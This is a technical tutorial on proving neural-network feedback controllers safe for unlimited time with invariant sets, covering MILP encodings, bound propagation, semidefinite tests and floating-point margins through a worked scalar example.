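# Proving neural feedback loops safe for unlimited time with invariant sets

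## Reachable sets, horizons and sets that are never left

A neural feedback loop is a control system in which a neural network controls a physical process. At each time step, the network takes the current state of the process, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and returns a control input. This input moves the process to a new state, which the network takes at the next step. Engineers usually train these controllers on data or in simulation, but a controller that does well in tests may still cause a collision from a rare starting state. Verification aims to prove that no such state exists. One family of methods computes every state the loop could reach, one step at a time, so its proofs cover only a limited time. Another approach is to find an invariant set, a region that the loop never leaves once inside, which gives a proof for unlimited time from the analysis of a single step.

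### The loop and a one-dimensional example

Write x for the state, a vector of n real numbers, and u for the control input. The plant, control theory's word for the process under control, is a function f that gives the next state f(x, u). The controller is a function π. Together they form the closed loop

x+ = F(x) = f(x, π(x)),

where x+ is the state one step later. Most controllers in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry; the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. The resulting function π is piecewise linear: the state space splits into regions with flat sides, and on each region π is a linear function plus a constant. Exact analysis is therefore possible with mixed-integer programming, but Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, warns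 that solve times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

A loop with a single state variable is enough to show most of what can go right and wrong. Take the plant x+ = 1.5x + u, which without control moves away from 0 by half its distance at every step. Let the controller be the ReLU network

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1).

The controller's output is u = −clip(x, −1, 1), which equals −x for x between −1 and 1, stays at −1 for x above 1, and stays at 1 for x below −1. The controller pushes back in proportion to the error until it reaches its maximum force, as real actuators do. The safe states are those with |x| ≤ 5.

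Substituting the controller into the plant gives F(x) = 0.5x for |x| ≤ 1, so the state halves at every step in that range. For |x| > 1 the controller is at its limit and F(x) = 1.5x − sign(x), so the state moves toward 0 only while |x| < 2. The fixed points, where F(x) = x, are 0 and ±2. A state that starts strictly between −2 and 2 converges to 0. If it starts at x > 2, then x+ − 2 = 1.5(x − 2), so its distance from 2 grows by half at each step until the state passes 5. By symmetry, a state that starts below −2 moves away from −2 at the same rate until it passes −5.

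### Reachable sets up to a horizon

Let X₀ be the set of initial states. The reachable set Rₜ contains every state the loop can be in after t steps, so R₀ = X₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = F(Rₜ). The loop is safe up to a horizon T if Rₜ contains no unsafe state for every t from 0 to T.

Exact reachable sets are rarely practical to compute, so tools compute over-approximations, which contain the true sets and are usually larger. Here, post(S) denotes a tool's over-approximation of the states reachable from S in one step, so F(S) ⊆ post(S). If an over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true reachable set. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because they may all lie outside the true reachable set.

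A step-by-step analysis applies post to its own previous output. Surplus states from one step become possible starting states for the next, where the plant may stretch them and the tool adds more surplus. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, call this accumulation of error in the closed loop the wrapping effect. In the scalar example, suppose a tool first bounds the network's output and then combines every possible output with every possible state. From X₀ = [−1, 1] it finds outputs in [−1, 1] and a next set of [−2.5, 2.5]. The following sets are [−4.75, 4.75] and [−8.125, 8.125], so at the third step the tool can no longer exclude unsafe states, even though the true reachable set has shrunk to [−0.125, 0.125]. The loop is stable because the network pushes left when the state is on the right, and the tool loses this information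 when it combines every output with every state.

Everett measured the effect on a double integrator, a plant with a position and a velocity, under a ReLU controller with two hidden layers of five neurons. The error was the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1. Two methods that analysed the network and plant separately had errors of 654,556 and 70,218, while four that analysed them jointly had errors between 12 and 1,590. The most accurate method took 670 seconds. Another of the joint methods split the initial set into 16 pieces and reached an error of 34 in about a quarter of a second. Better methods can evidently shrink the error by several orders of magnitude, but the bounds of all the methods got looser as time advanced.

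Even exact reachable sets cannot remove the horizon, because a proof for T steps does not cover step T + 1. In the scalar example, a loop that starts at x = 2 + 3·(2/3)ᵀ reaches exactly 5 after T steps, which is still safe, and 6.5 one step later. Such a starting state exists for every T, and it gets closer to 2 as T grows. From x = 2.1, the loop stays safe for eight steps and fails on the ninth, though its first few states (2.15, 2.225, 2.34) do not look alarming.

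### Invariant sets and the induction argument

Safety in the full sense is a requirement on every future step. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the "always" operator with which temporal logic, a formal language for behaviour over time, expresses such requirements. To prove one, it is enough to find a set S that meets three conditions:

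1. S contains all initial states: X₀ ⊆ S.
2. The loop maps S into itself: F(S) ⊆ S.
3. S contains no unsafe state.

A set that meets condition 2 is called an invariant set, or a positively or forward invariant set. Safety follows from the three conditions by induction. The initial state lies in S by condition 1. If the state at step t lies in S, then by condition 2 so does the state at step t + 1. Every state of every trajectory therefore lies in S, and by condition 3 no state in S is unsafe. Computer scientists use the same argument for programs, and Ghorbal and Sogokon (2021) point out in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* that the "inductive invariant" of computer science is the counterpart of a positively invariant set.

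A tool can establish condition 2 without computing F(S) exactly. If post(S) ⊆ S, then F(S) ⊆ S, and S is called inductive. Over-approximation errors do not accumulate, because the tool computes only one step from S and never feeds the result back. The test is conservative, as Blanchini and Miani (2008) use the word in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*. Passing it implies condition 2, but a set can satisfy condition 2 and still fail. For example, [−1, 1] fails with the crude tool above, which computes post([−1, 1]) = [−2.5, 2.5], even though the loop maps [−1, 1] into [−0.5, 0.5].

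In the scalar example, every interval [−r, r] with r ≤ 2 is invariant. F is increasing, so it maps [−r, r] to [−F(r), F(r)], and F(r) ≤ r for r up to the fixed point at 2. The largest invariant set inside the safe states is [−2, 2], because every trajectory that starts outside it eventually passes 5 or −5. The whole real line is also invariant, but it includes unsafe states. Even a perfect method could therefore certify only 40 per cent of the safe interval unless the controller were changed.

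Neither the safe set nor the initial set needs to be invariant. In this example neither is, since F(5) = 6.5 lies outside the safe interval [−5, 5] and the loop maps the initial set [1.5, 1.9] to [1.25, 1.85]. The proof for these initial states needs an invariant set S that contains the initial set and lies inside the safe set, such as [−1.9, 1.9], and most of the effort goes into finding it.

When a loop is safe for all time, a suitable S always exists, because the union of all its reachable sets contains X₀, is invariant and avoids the unsafe states. But there may be no way to write that union down. Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether it ever reaches a given set of target states. Their plant just takes the network's output as the new state. The network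 has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, enough to carry out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose memory is two whole numbers. An algorithm that decided reachability for these loops would also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

Some safe loops of this kind therefore cannot be proved safe by an invariant set made of finitely many pieces with flat sides and rational coefficients. If all of them had such a set, a program could simulate the loop while trying out candidate sets, and would always determine whether the loop is safe. So every search method for invariant sets must fail on some safe loops, though loops built to imitate computers are not typical of control practice.

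### Disturbances and the choice of input

Real plants are subject to wind, friction and sensor error, which a model can represent as a disturbance w from a bounded set W. The loop becomes x+ = f(x, π(x), w). A set S is robust invariant if the next state lies in S for every x in S and every w in W. With a disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction, the interval [−2, 2] in the scalar example is no longer invariant, since even the smallest outward disturbance at x = 2 starts the drift towards 5. The interval [−1.8, 1.8] is robust invariant, because the undisturbed loop moves from 1.8 to 1.7 and the worst disturbance brings it back to exactly 1.8.

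A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. The definition involves no particular controller. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator can deliver inputs up to 2 in size. Then [−4, 4] is control-invariant, because at x = 4 the input −2 holds the state where it is. But the network's inputs are at most 1 in size, and under its control the state goes from 3 to 3.5, 4.25 and 5.375. Control invariance therefore shows that some controller can keep the state in the set, but not that the trained network does. Some papers on neural controllers use "control-invariant" differently, for a set that one fixed network keeps invariant, which is an invariant set in the sense of condition 2.

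### Boxes, polytopes and templates

To compute with sets of states, a tool needs a finite description of them. The simplest is a box, which gives each state variable its own interval. A polyhedron, called a polytope when it is bounded, is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. The vector aᵢ sets the direction a facet faces, and the offset bᵢ sets how far out it lies.

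The support function of a set S measures how far S extends in a direction d. It is the maximum of d·x over all x in S. For the square with corners at (±1, ±1), this maximum is 1 in the direction (1, 0) and 2 in the direction (1, 1). A template polyhedron is a polyhedron with directions a₁, …, aₘ chosen in advance, so only the m offsets remain to be computed. A box is the template polyhedron whose directions are the positive and negative coordinate axes. In two dimensions, adding the diagonals gives octagons.

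With templates, the one-step test requires maximizing aᵢ·F(x) over all x in S for each direction aᵢ. Everett formulates the reachability problem this way and shows that the exact maxima give the tightest template polyhedron around the next states, while any upper bounds on the maxima give a valid but larger one. S passes the test if no computed value exceeds the corresponding offset bᵢ. For S = [−1.5, 1.5] in the scalar example, the maximum is 1.25 in both directions, right and left. This is below the offset of 1.5, so S is invariant. In higher dimensions F(S) is usually a bent shape, because F has a kink wherever a ReLU switches on or off, and the template polyhedron around it includes states that the loop cannot reach. These extra states don't affect the containment test, because S is an intersection of half-spaces and F(S) lies inside S exactly when it lies inside each of them.

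### Early history

Mathematicians studied set invariance long before neural control existed. Nagumo (1942) gave the first necessary and sufficient condition for a closed set to be invariant under a differential equation. Informally, the motion at every boundary point must point inward or along the boundary. *Flow-invariant sets* recounts that several mathematicians, among them Bony, Brezis, Crandall, Hartman and Yorke, worked on the question independently in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

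Control theorists came to the subject from a different problem, choosing inputs that keep an uncertain system within bounds. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) studied feedback that guarantees this despite disturbances. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) extended the problem to infinite time. It defines an operator R that keeps only the states of a region X from which some allowed input guarantees that the next state is also in X. A region is "strongly reachable", in today's terms robust control-invariant, exactly when R(X) = X. If some controller can keep the system in X forever from at least one starting state, X contains a largest such region.

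Applying R repeatedly does not always find that region, as Bertsekas showed with a scalar counterexample. Some systems have states from which, for any number of steps fixed in advance, some controller can keep the system in X for that long, but no controller can keep it there forever. This can happen because the choice of controller may depend on the number of steps. A compactness condition rules it out, and that condition holds, for instance, when the relevant sets are closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous and the disturbance is added to the next state. The problem also cannot occur in a loop with a fixed network, because there is no controller to choose and a trajectory that is safe for every finite number of steps is safe forever.

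By 1999, the literature was large enough that Blanchini's survey, *Set invariance in control*, listed 178 references. Blanchini and Miani recall that control theorists abandoned the set-based methods of the early decades because the computers of the time could not carry them out, and they wrote their book partly to re-examine those methods with modern machines. Neural networks have since made computation difficult again. According to Harapanahalli and colleagues, classical techniques for certifying invariant sets generally fail when applied naively to loops with high-dimensional, highly nonlinear network controllers.

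## Checking that one step maps a candidate set into itself

Before a tool can search for an invariant set, it needs a way to check a candidate. For a polytope S = {x : Cx ≤ c}, where the row Cᵢ holds a facet's direction and cᵢ its offset, the one-step test is to check, for every row i, that

max { Cᵢ·F(x) : x ∈ S } ≤ cᵢ.

A box in n dimensions has 2n facets, so the check takes 2n maximizations. These are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel and stop as soon as one facet fails.

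If the loop were linear, each maximization would be a linear program. A ReLU network makes Cᵢ·F(x) piecewise linear, and it can have many local maxima. Sampling or gradient ascent may miss the global maximum, so neither can prove invariance. They can disprove it by finding a single state x in S with Cᵢ·F(x) > cᵢ, which anyone can check by running the loop for one step from x. A proof needs an upper bound on Cᵢ·F(x) that holds for all of S.

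### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

One way to get the exact maximum is to solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025), a survey, recommends this because standard solvers find the global optimum of such programs.

Take a single neuron y = max(0, z), and suppose its input z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number h. Add a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

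y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ z − l(1 − t),  y ≤ h·t.

If t = 1, the second and third inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. If t = 0, the first and fourth force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the input-output pairs of the ReLU. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) encodes whole networks in this form, with one binary variable per neuron. Other papers use a "big-M" version, which replaces both −l and h with one large constant M and needs no separate bounds for each neuron.

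In the scalar example, take S = [−1.8, 1.8]. The network's two neurons have inputs z₁ = x + 1, which lies between −0.8 and 2.8, and z₂ = x − 1, which lies between −2.8 and 0.8. For the right-hand facet the program is:

maximize 1.5x + 1 − y₁ + y₂
subject to −1.8 ≤ x ≤ 1.8,
y₁ ≥ 0,  y₁ ≥ x + 1,  y₁ ≤ x + 1 + 0.8(1 − t₁),  y₁ ≤ 2.8t₁,
y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ ≥ x − 1,  y₂ ≤ x − 1 + 2.8(1 − t₂),  y₂ ≤ 0.8t₂,
t₁, t₂ ∈ {0, 1}.

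Two binary variables have four combinations of values, few enough to work through by hand.

| t₁ | t₂ | States allowed | Next state | Largest next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.8 ≤ x ≤ −1 | 1.5x + 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.5x | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.8 | 1.5x − 1 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – | – |

The maximum is 1.7, below the offset of 1.8. By symmetry, the left-hand facet gives the same value, so [−1.8, 1.8] is invariant.

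With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a solver tries to avoid checking most of them. It first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is at least the true one. If this bound is too high to prove that the step maps the set into itself, the solver fixes one binary variable at 0 and then at 1, bounds both cases, and discards any case whose bound shows that it cannot change the answer.

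How much the solver has to branch depends on the neuron bounds. With the bounds used above, the first linear program returns 1.7 and the solver doesn't need to branch. With M = 10 for both neurons, it returns 6.3, and the solver has to branch on t₂, which gives 0.5 for t₂ = 0 and 1.7 for t₂ = 1. For this reason, *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) recommends computing bounds for each neuron, with interval arithmetic or small linear programs.

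A linear plant adds only linear constraints to the program. A piecewise linear plant also fits, since Schwan and colleagues prove that the composition of two functions with exact MILP encodings has one too. A plant with sines or products of states does not fit, so the usual approach is to bound it from above and below. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) divides the state space into cells and bounds the plant on each cell between two linear functions. The program then gives a valid upper bound on the maximum instead of its exact value.

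### An early test on a neural controller

Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, applied the MILP test to a linear plant with two states. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons to imitate a model predictive controller, which solves a small planning problem at every step. They then adjusted the last layer so that the network acts as a standard linear controller near the origin, and added two layers that clip the output to the actuator's range of −1 to 1.

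They computed their candidate, a polygon with ten facets, from the predictive controller with a planning horizon of three steps. By solving ten maximization problems, one per facet, they showed that the loop maps the polygon into itself. The polygon also lies within the state limits of ±5, so any trajectory that starts in it respects both the state and the input limits forever. Their paper, like some others, calls such a set "control-invariant". By chaining six copies of the encoding, they also proved that every trajectory that starts in the polygon converges to the origin.

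Karg and Lucia describe the plant as a double integrator, but the matrices they print belong to a different system. The state matrix is

A = [0.5403, −0.8415; 0.8415, 0.5403],

whose entries are the cosine and sine of 1. It rotates the state by one radian per step, as a frictionless oscillator would. A double integrator drifts away from the origin whenever its velocity is not zero, while a rotation keeps the state at the same distance, so the network had an easier task than the label suggests. It still had something to do. A rotation preserves area, so it could map a polygon into itself only by mapping it exactly onto itself, and no polygon is symmetric under a turn of one radian.

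The encoding requires M to be larger than the largest output of any neuron, but M must also be at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative input. Suppose M = 5 and some state gives a neuron the input −10. Then neither value of t satisfies the constraints, so the program excludes that state without warning, and the maximum it reports may be too low. The simplest safeguard is to compute bounds for each neuron first.

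### Bound propagation through the whole loop

Upper bounds on the maxima are enough for the test. Bound propagation computes them quickly, and branch and bound tightens them where necessary. α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier that runs on GPUs, combines the two methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it for control problems.

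The user first writes the closed loop of network and plant as a single computation graph, a chart of elementary operations in which each result feeds the next. The operations can include ReLU, tanh, sine, multiplication, division and many others, so the plant may be nonlinear.

The verifier then replaces every nonlinear operation with two straight lines, one below it and one above. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, these are

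αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound Cᵢ·F(x) from above, the verifier works backwards from the output. If a neuron has a positive coefficient, the verifier substitutes the neuron's upper line, and if the coefficient is negative, its lower line. Once it reaches the input, a single linear function of x remains that lies above Cᵢ·F(x) on the whole box. Maximizing a linear function over a box is trivial, since each coordinate simply goes to one end of its interval. According to Li and colleagues, the whole pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

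In the scalar example the quantity to bound is 1.5x + 1 − y₁ + y₂ on [−1.8, 1.8]. The first neuron has a negative coefficient, so it gets its lower line, which is x + 1 if α = 1. The second gets its upper line, (2/9)(x + 1.8). The sum is

1.5x + 1 − (x + 1) + (2/9)(x + 1.8) = (13/18)x + 0.4,

which is at most 1.7, so the interval passes in one pass. The −x from the network has cancelled most of the 1.5x from the plant. A tool that bounds the network separately gets 3.7 and cannot certify the interval.

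The choice of α also matters. With α = 0 the bound is 4.5, which is above 1.8, so the test is inconclusive. Branch and bound can tighten the bound by splitting the interval at 0, because on each half one neuron no longer switches and so needs no approximation. On the right half, x + 1 is always positive, so the first neuron outputs x + 1 and the bound falls to 1.7. On the left half, x − 1 is always negative, so the second neuron outputs 0 and the bound is 1. Both bounds are below 1.8, so the test passes.

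α,β-CROWN automates both remedies. It can tune each α by gradient methods, and it cuts boxes in two until every piece passes or time runs out, with tens of thousands of pieces on a GPU at once. To decide where to cut, it can take the longest edge, or the coordinate whose slope times width is largest in the current linear bound. It can also split on whether a neuron is on or off, as a MILP solver does.

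To check an invariant set, Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, treat the loop as one large network from the current state to the next. They pass the candidate box to α,β-CROWN twice, once as the set of allowed inputs and once as the set that must contain all outputs. The verifier returns one of three answers:

- "True" is a proof that the loop maps the box into itself, so the box is invariant.
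- "False" means that some state in the box leaves it in one step, so the box is not invariant.
- "Unknown" means that the time limit ran out first.

A typical run starts with a gradient search for a state in the set that one step maps outside it, because finding one quickly makes a proof attempt unnecessary. If the search finds none, the verifier runs a single pass of bound propagation, and it starts branch and bound only if that pass is inconclusive.

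The input set has to be a box, which is a real restriction, because an invariant set of a strongly nonlinear loop is unlikely to be one, as Song and colleagues point out. The set that contains the outputs can be any polytope, though, and there is a standard way around the restriction on inputs. To test a polytope S, enclose it in a box B and ask the verifier to prove, for every x in B and every facet i, that

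x lies outside S, or Cᵢ·F(x) < cᵢ.

Li and colleagues use this method for sets of the form V(x) < ρ, where V is an energy-like function that should decrease along trajectories. They warn against the simpler approach of requiring the condition everywhere in B, because it tends to fail there even when it holds on the smaller set. The method can also handle disturbances by treating them as extra inputs with their own intervals.

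### Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programming

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that the function always satisfies. For a ReLU with input z and output y, these are y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. For tanh, they can be derived from its slope, which is always between 0 and 1. Any two neurons with the same activation function also satisfy a joint inequality, even in different layers, and these joint inequalities tighten the bounds considerably for deep networks.

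The proof shows that cᵢ − Cᵢ·F(x) is never negative on S by writing it as a weighted sum of the known quadratic expressions, with non-negative weights on the inequalities, plus a remainder that is never negative anywhere. The remainder is quadratic, so this last condition holds exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding suitable weights is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem with no binary variables. The same program can also minimize the offset cᵢ, which gives the smallest upper bound on Cᵢ·F(x) that the method can prove.

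Fazlyab and colleagues solved one such program per facet for an unstable linear plant with two states. They had trained the controller, a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, on 6,284 states to imitate a predictive controller. They tested boxes centred on the origin, and the largest that passed extended 0.65 in each direction. When a box fails, the program does not produce a violating state, so the test cannot show whether the box is not invariant or the bound is too loose.

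### Enumerating the linear pieces

A MILP with n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of binary values, but most of them match no state at all, like the last row of the table for the scalar example. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along one hyperplane in the state space. In d dimensions, N hyperplanes cut the space into at most

1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + … + N!/(d!(N − d)!)

regions. Ten neurons and two states allow at most 56 regions, against 1,024 combinations. On each region the network is linear, so a linear program per facet completes the test there.

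*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* uses this count to prove that, for a fixed state dimension, the time to verify a one-hidden-layer ReLU network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The same holds for two-level lattice networks, which take the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions and then the maximum over the groups. The controller in the scalar example can be written this way, as max(−1, min(1, −x)). Its linear functions −1, 1 and −x change order only at x = −1 and x = 1, so there are three regions to check, which match the three non-empty rows of the table.

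Every continuous piecewise linear function, and so every ReLU controller, has a lattice form, but the theorem doesn't make all ReLU controllers easy to verify. Converting a deep network to lattice form can make it exponentially larger. Verification time also grows exponentially with the state dimension, which is unavoidable in some cases unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. For example, a network with 100 neurons in one hidden layer has at most 5,051 regions with two states, but the limit rises to about 1.3 billion with six.

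The paper's experiments also tested invariance, using random lattice networks as controllers, random linear plants and random polytopes. None of the polytopes was invariant. The runs were fast because the program could stop at the first violating state, whereas proving invariance requires checking every region. The running times are therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to confirm that a set is invariant.

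### Comparing the tests

| Test | Upper bound | Activation functions | Plant | Growth of cost | If the set does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP | Exact | ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | Linear or piecewise linear; others after enclosure | Exponential in the number of neurons at worst | A state that leaves the set, or no answer in time |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Loose at first, tighter with each split | Most common ones | Any built from supported operations | Cheap per pass, but the number of splits can explode | A state that leaves the set, or "unknown" |
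| Semidefinite program | Usually loose | Most common ones | Linear in the published invariance test | Polynomial, but heavy for large networks | Inconclusive |
| Region enumeration | Exact | ReLU, in one-hidden-layer or lattice networks | Linear | Polynomial in the number of neurons, exponential in the state dimension | A state that leaves the set |

Fazlyab and colleagues measured the trade-off between precision and computation time on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks for each depth. With one hidden layer, the MILP found the exact maximum of 1.07 in 0.04 seconds, and the semidefinite program proved an upper bound of 1.12 in 0.82 seconds. With two layers, the MILP took 26 seconds to find a maximum of 2.04, while the semidefinite program took 8 seconds to prove an upper bound of 2.52. They report no MILP results for three or more layers. With five layers, the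 semidefinite program proved a bound of 219 in under three minutes. A simple linear relaxation took negligible time, but its bound for five layers was 3,005.

Since these 2019 experiments, bound propagation on GPUs has run much faster than MILP on some benchmarks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their tool CLIPPER, which applies branch and bound to the loop's computation graph, with two tools that encode the loop as a MILP. On a four-state benchmark, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds and the MILP tools took 562 and 984 seconds. On a unicycle model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and the MILP tools took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. The MILP tools could handle only four of the twelve problems, mainly because most of the other controllers were not pure ReLU networks.

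These problems all cover 10 to 50 steps. A one-step test contains only one copy of the network, so the gap may well be smaller there. The comparison also shows a limit of bound propagation, since neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools solved a 12-state quadrotor problem. State dimension is part of the difficulty, because cutting every coordinate into four intervals gives 16 boxes in two dimensions and about 17 million in twelve.

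For a small ReLU network and a linear plant, a MILP is usually the best choice because it either proves the set invariant or finds a state that leaves it. For a larger network, a tanh controller or a nonlinear plant, bound propagation with branch and bound is the method to try first. The semidefinite test suits fewer cases, those where the network is too deep for a MILP and a somewhat loose bound is acceptable.

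A violating state from any of these tests shows only that S is not invariant. The loop may still be safe from every state in S, because a trajectory can leave S without leaving the safe states. An inconclusive answer leaves open whether S is invariant. Such answers are common when bounds are loose, as in the scalar example, which gave 4.5 instead of 1.7.

### Tolerances and floating-point arithmetic

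The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but solvers round numbers and accept small constraint violations. These errors are usually harmless, but an invariance proof covers unlimited time, over which a tiny error can grow. In the scalar example, the loop maps the right end of the interval [−2.0000001, 2.0000001] to 2.00000015, which is 0.00000005 outside the interval. A solver with a tolerance of 0.000001 may accept this interval, but a trajectory starting at its right end drifts outward and passes the safety limit of 5 after 43 steps.

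The simplest protection is to require the computed bound to be below cᵢ by more than the tolerance. The interval [−1.8, 1.8] passes with a margin of 0.1. A MILP user should also compare cᵢ with the solver's proved upper bound on the maximum, not with the value at the best state found so far, which is only a lower bound. Solvers stop when these two bounds are close, so they may still differ.

Conversely, α,β-CROWN cannot confirm a set that is only just invariant, because it proves only strict inequalities. For [−2, 2], the largest invariant interval in the example, the true maximum equals the offset. The verifier can confirm [−1.999, 1.999], which is almost as large. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) has the same limitation when it uses the verifier to check robust invariance, and it leaves out a small region around the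 origin.

A correct proof about the network's exact output may not hold for the controller on the vehicle, which rounds its calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that no leading verifier they know of guarantees the output of a deployed network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network. For invariant sets, a margin also helps with rounding, which acts on the loop like a small disturbance at every step. Since [−1.8, 1.8] is robust invariant for disturbances of up to 0.1, it remains invariant for the rounded loop if rounding provably changes the next state by less than 0.1.

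## Why a safe set can fail the one-step check

A candidate set can fail the one-step check because the loop takes some states in the set outside it, or because the set is invariant but the computed bounds are too loose to prove it. In both cases, the loop may still be safe when it starts from any state in the set. The two problems have different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

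### Safe sets that are not invariant

The interval [1.5, 1.9] from the scalar example is safe but fails the one-step check, because one step maps it to [1.25, 1.85]. The state 1.5 moves to 1.25 and never returns to the interval, since the loop moves every state between 0 and 2 closer to 0. More precise bounds cannot help, because even the exact test fails, so the candidate has to change. Lowering its left end to 0 is enough, as the loop maps [0, 1.9] to [0, 1.85]. Raising its right end past 2 would add states from which the loop becomes unsafe.

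### Bounds that lose the controller's effect

The interval [−c, c] is invariant for every c up to 2, but whether a tool can prove this depends on how it bounds the network. A tool that applies interval arithmetic to the plant and controller separately bounds the plant's term 1.5x by 1.5c and the control input by min(c, 1). The sum of these bounds, 1.5c + min(c, 1), exceeds c for every positive c, so the tool cannot prove invariance for any of these intervals, even tiny ones where the loop halves the state at every step.

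A linear bound does better because it changes with x. The next state is 1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1), so an upper bound on it needs a lower bound on the clip function. For c ≥ 1, the line s·x − (1 − s) never rises above the clip function on [−c, c] if its slope s is between 0 and 2/(c + 1). Substituting it gives

1.5x − clip(x, −1, 1) ≤ (1.5 − s)x + 1 − s ≤ 1.5c + 1 − s(c + 1).

The steeper the line, the lower the bound:

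| Slope s | Bound on the next state | Interval passes for | Bound at c = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5c + 1 | no c | 3.7 |
| 1/c | 1.5c − 1/c | c ≤ √2 | 2.14 |
| 2/(c + 1) | 1.5c − 1 | c ≤ 2 | 1.7 |

A slope of 0 gives the interval arithmetic bound. The slope 1/c comes from joining the two ends of the clip function's graph, (−c, −1) and (c, 1), and shifting the line down until it lies below the graph. This natural choice certifies intervals only up to c = √2, about 71 per cent of the true limit. The line with slope 2/(c + 1) gives the exact bound because it touches the graph at x = c, where the next state is largest. Steeper lines, up to a slope of 1.5, also give the exact bound if they are shifted further down. For c = 1.8, any slope from 5/7 to 1.5 therefore gives the exact bound. The single pass of bound propagation that certified [−1.8, 1.8] in the previous section used a slope of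 7/9, which is in this range.

The slope measures how much of the controller's stabilizing effect the bound keeps. Losing this effect can defeat a tool even when the plant is stable without any control. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, give a continuous-time example, in which a dot marks a rate of change:

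ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,  u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

In continuous time, a box is invariant if the motion on its sides never points outward. With the controller switched off, the box |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂ is invariant when ξ₁/ξ₂ is between 1/2 and 2. The controller speeds up convergence to the origin, but a tool that pairs every controller output with every state can no longer certify any box. At the state (0, ξ₂) on the top side, the tool must include u = 3ξ₂, which the controller gives at the opposite point (0, −ξ₂). With this output x₂ grows, so the motion points out of the box.

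Bounding the controller's output separately on each side of the box certifies ratios from 1/2 to 5/4. Analysing the closed loop as a whole extends the range to 5/2, which is exact. Jafarpour and colleagues write that separate bounds essentially treat the network as an adversary.

Joint bounds with a well-chosen slope can reduce looseness. So can splitting the candidate, as branch and bound does, and on small enough pieces even separate bounds may suffice. Shrinking the candidate can also help: with slope 1/c, [−1.4, 1.4] passes and [−1.8, 1.8] fails. But [1.5, 1.9] had to be enlarged, and larger sets usually make bounds looser. If the usual search for a violating state finds one, the set has to change. If a thorough search finds none, tighter bounds or smaller pieces are more likely to help.

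### Separate proofs for the network and the plant

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide the one-step check into two smaller proofs. These meet in a "bridge", a condition on the state x and the control input u:

1. If x is in S and u = π(x), then x and u satisfy the bridge.
2. If x and u satisfy the bridge, then f(x, u) is in S.

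A neural network verifier can prove condition 1. An SMT solver, a general-purpose program for logical and arithmetic constraints, checks condition 2, so neither tool has to handle the whole loop.

A bridge that restricts only u may not be enough, for the same reason that separate bounds fail in the scalar example. Zhou and Tripakis show this with a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its controller outputs −1 to count up and 1 to return to 0. The strongest condition on u alone is that it equals −1 or 1, which would let the counter go from 3 to 4. A working bridge has to include the condition that the output at 3 is 1.

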